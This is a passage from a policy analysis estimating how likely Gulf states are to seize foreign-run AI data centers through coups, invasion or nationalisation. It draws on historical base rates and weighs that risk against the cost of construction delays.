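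Six cases are too few to establish that a coup is harmless. Even if each new ruler had a 39% chance of expelling the foreign partner, six coups would pass without an expulsion about 5% of the time. Multiplying 0.6% by 39% gives a cautious estimate of 0.24% a year, or about 3.5% over 15 years. Laplace's rule instead adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the sample. It puts the chance of expulsion at one in eight, which gives about 0.08% a year, or 1% over 15 years.

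Neither estimate accounts for the good relations that most of those rulers already had with the foreign companies. An American operator could face worse odds if its landlord had just lost a dispute within the ruling family.

The rate for foreign occupation needs almost no reduction of this kind, since Iraq took control of whatever it wanted in Kuwait. It does need adjusting for geography, because applying Kuwait's experience equally to all six countries probably understates the risk to Kuwait and overstates the risk to the UAE, which the Gulf separates from Iran.

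Rates this low help explain why companies keep building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States worth about $10 billion over its life, and found that a one-year delay would cost about $543 million. A 0.24% annual chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $24 million a year, or less than $300 million over the 12 years in their model. This crude comparison covers only palace coups and ignores money already spent on chips, but it suggests that a company could sensibly accept that risk to open a year sooner.

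The United States government might weigh the same risk differently, because the operator would bear only part of the harm if a hostile ruler obtained an advanced model or a large share of America's computing capacity disappeared in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly warn that markets may not price in the geopolitical risks of concentrating data centers in the Gulf.

Control can also change without a change of ruler, and the region's oil history suggests this may be more common. By 1980 all six governments had taken at least 60% of their main foreign oil operations, usually by negotiation. Six cases in 330 state-years is 1.8% a year, three times the rate of palace coups. The takeovers came in one wave during the 1970s, however, so the annual average is misleading. Foreign companies also kept helping to run the fields in Abu Dhabi and Oman, so ownership changed more than daily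 operations did.

There is no comparable rate for emergency requisitions, because nobody appears to have counted the foreign-run installations that governments left alone.
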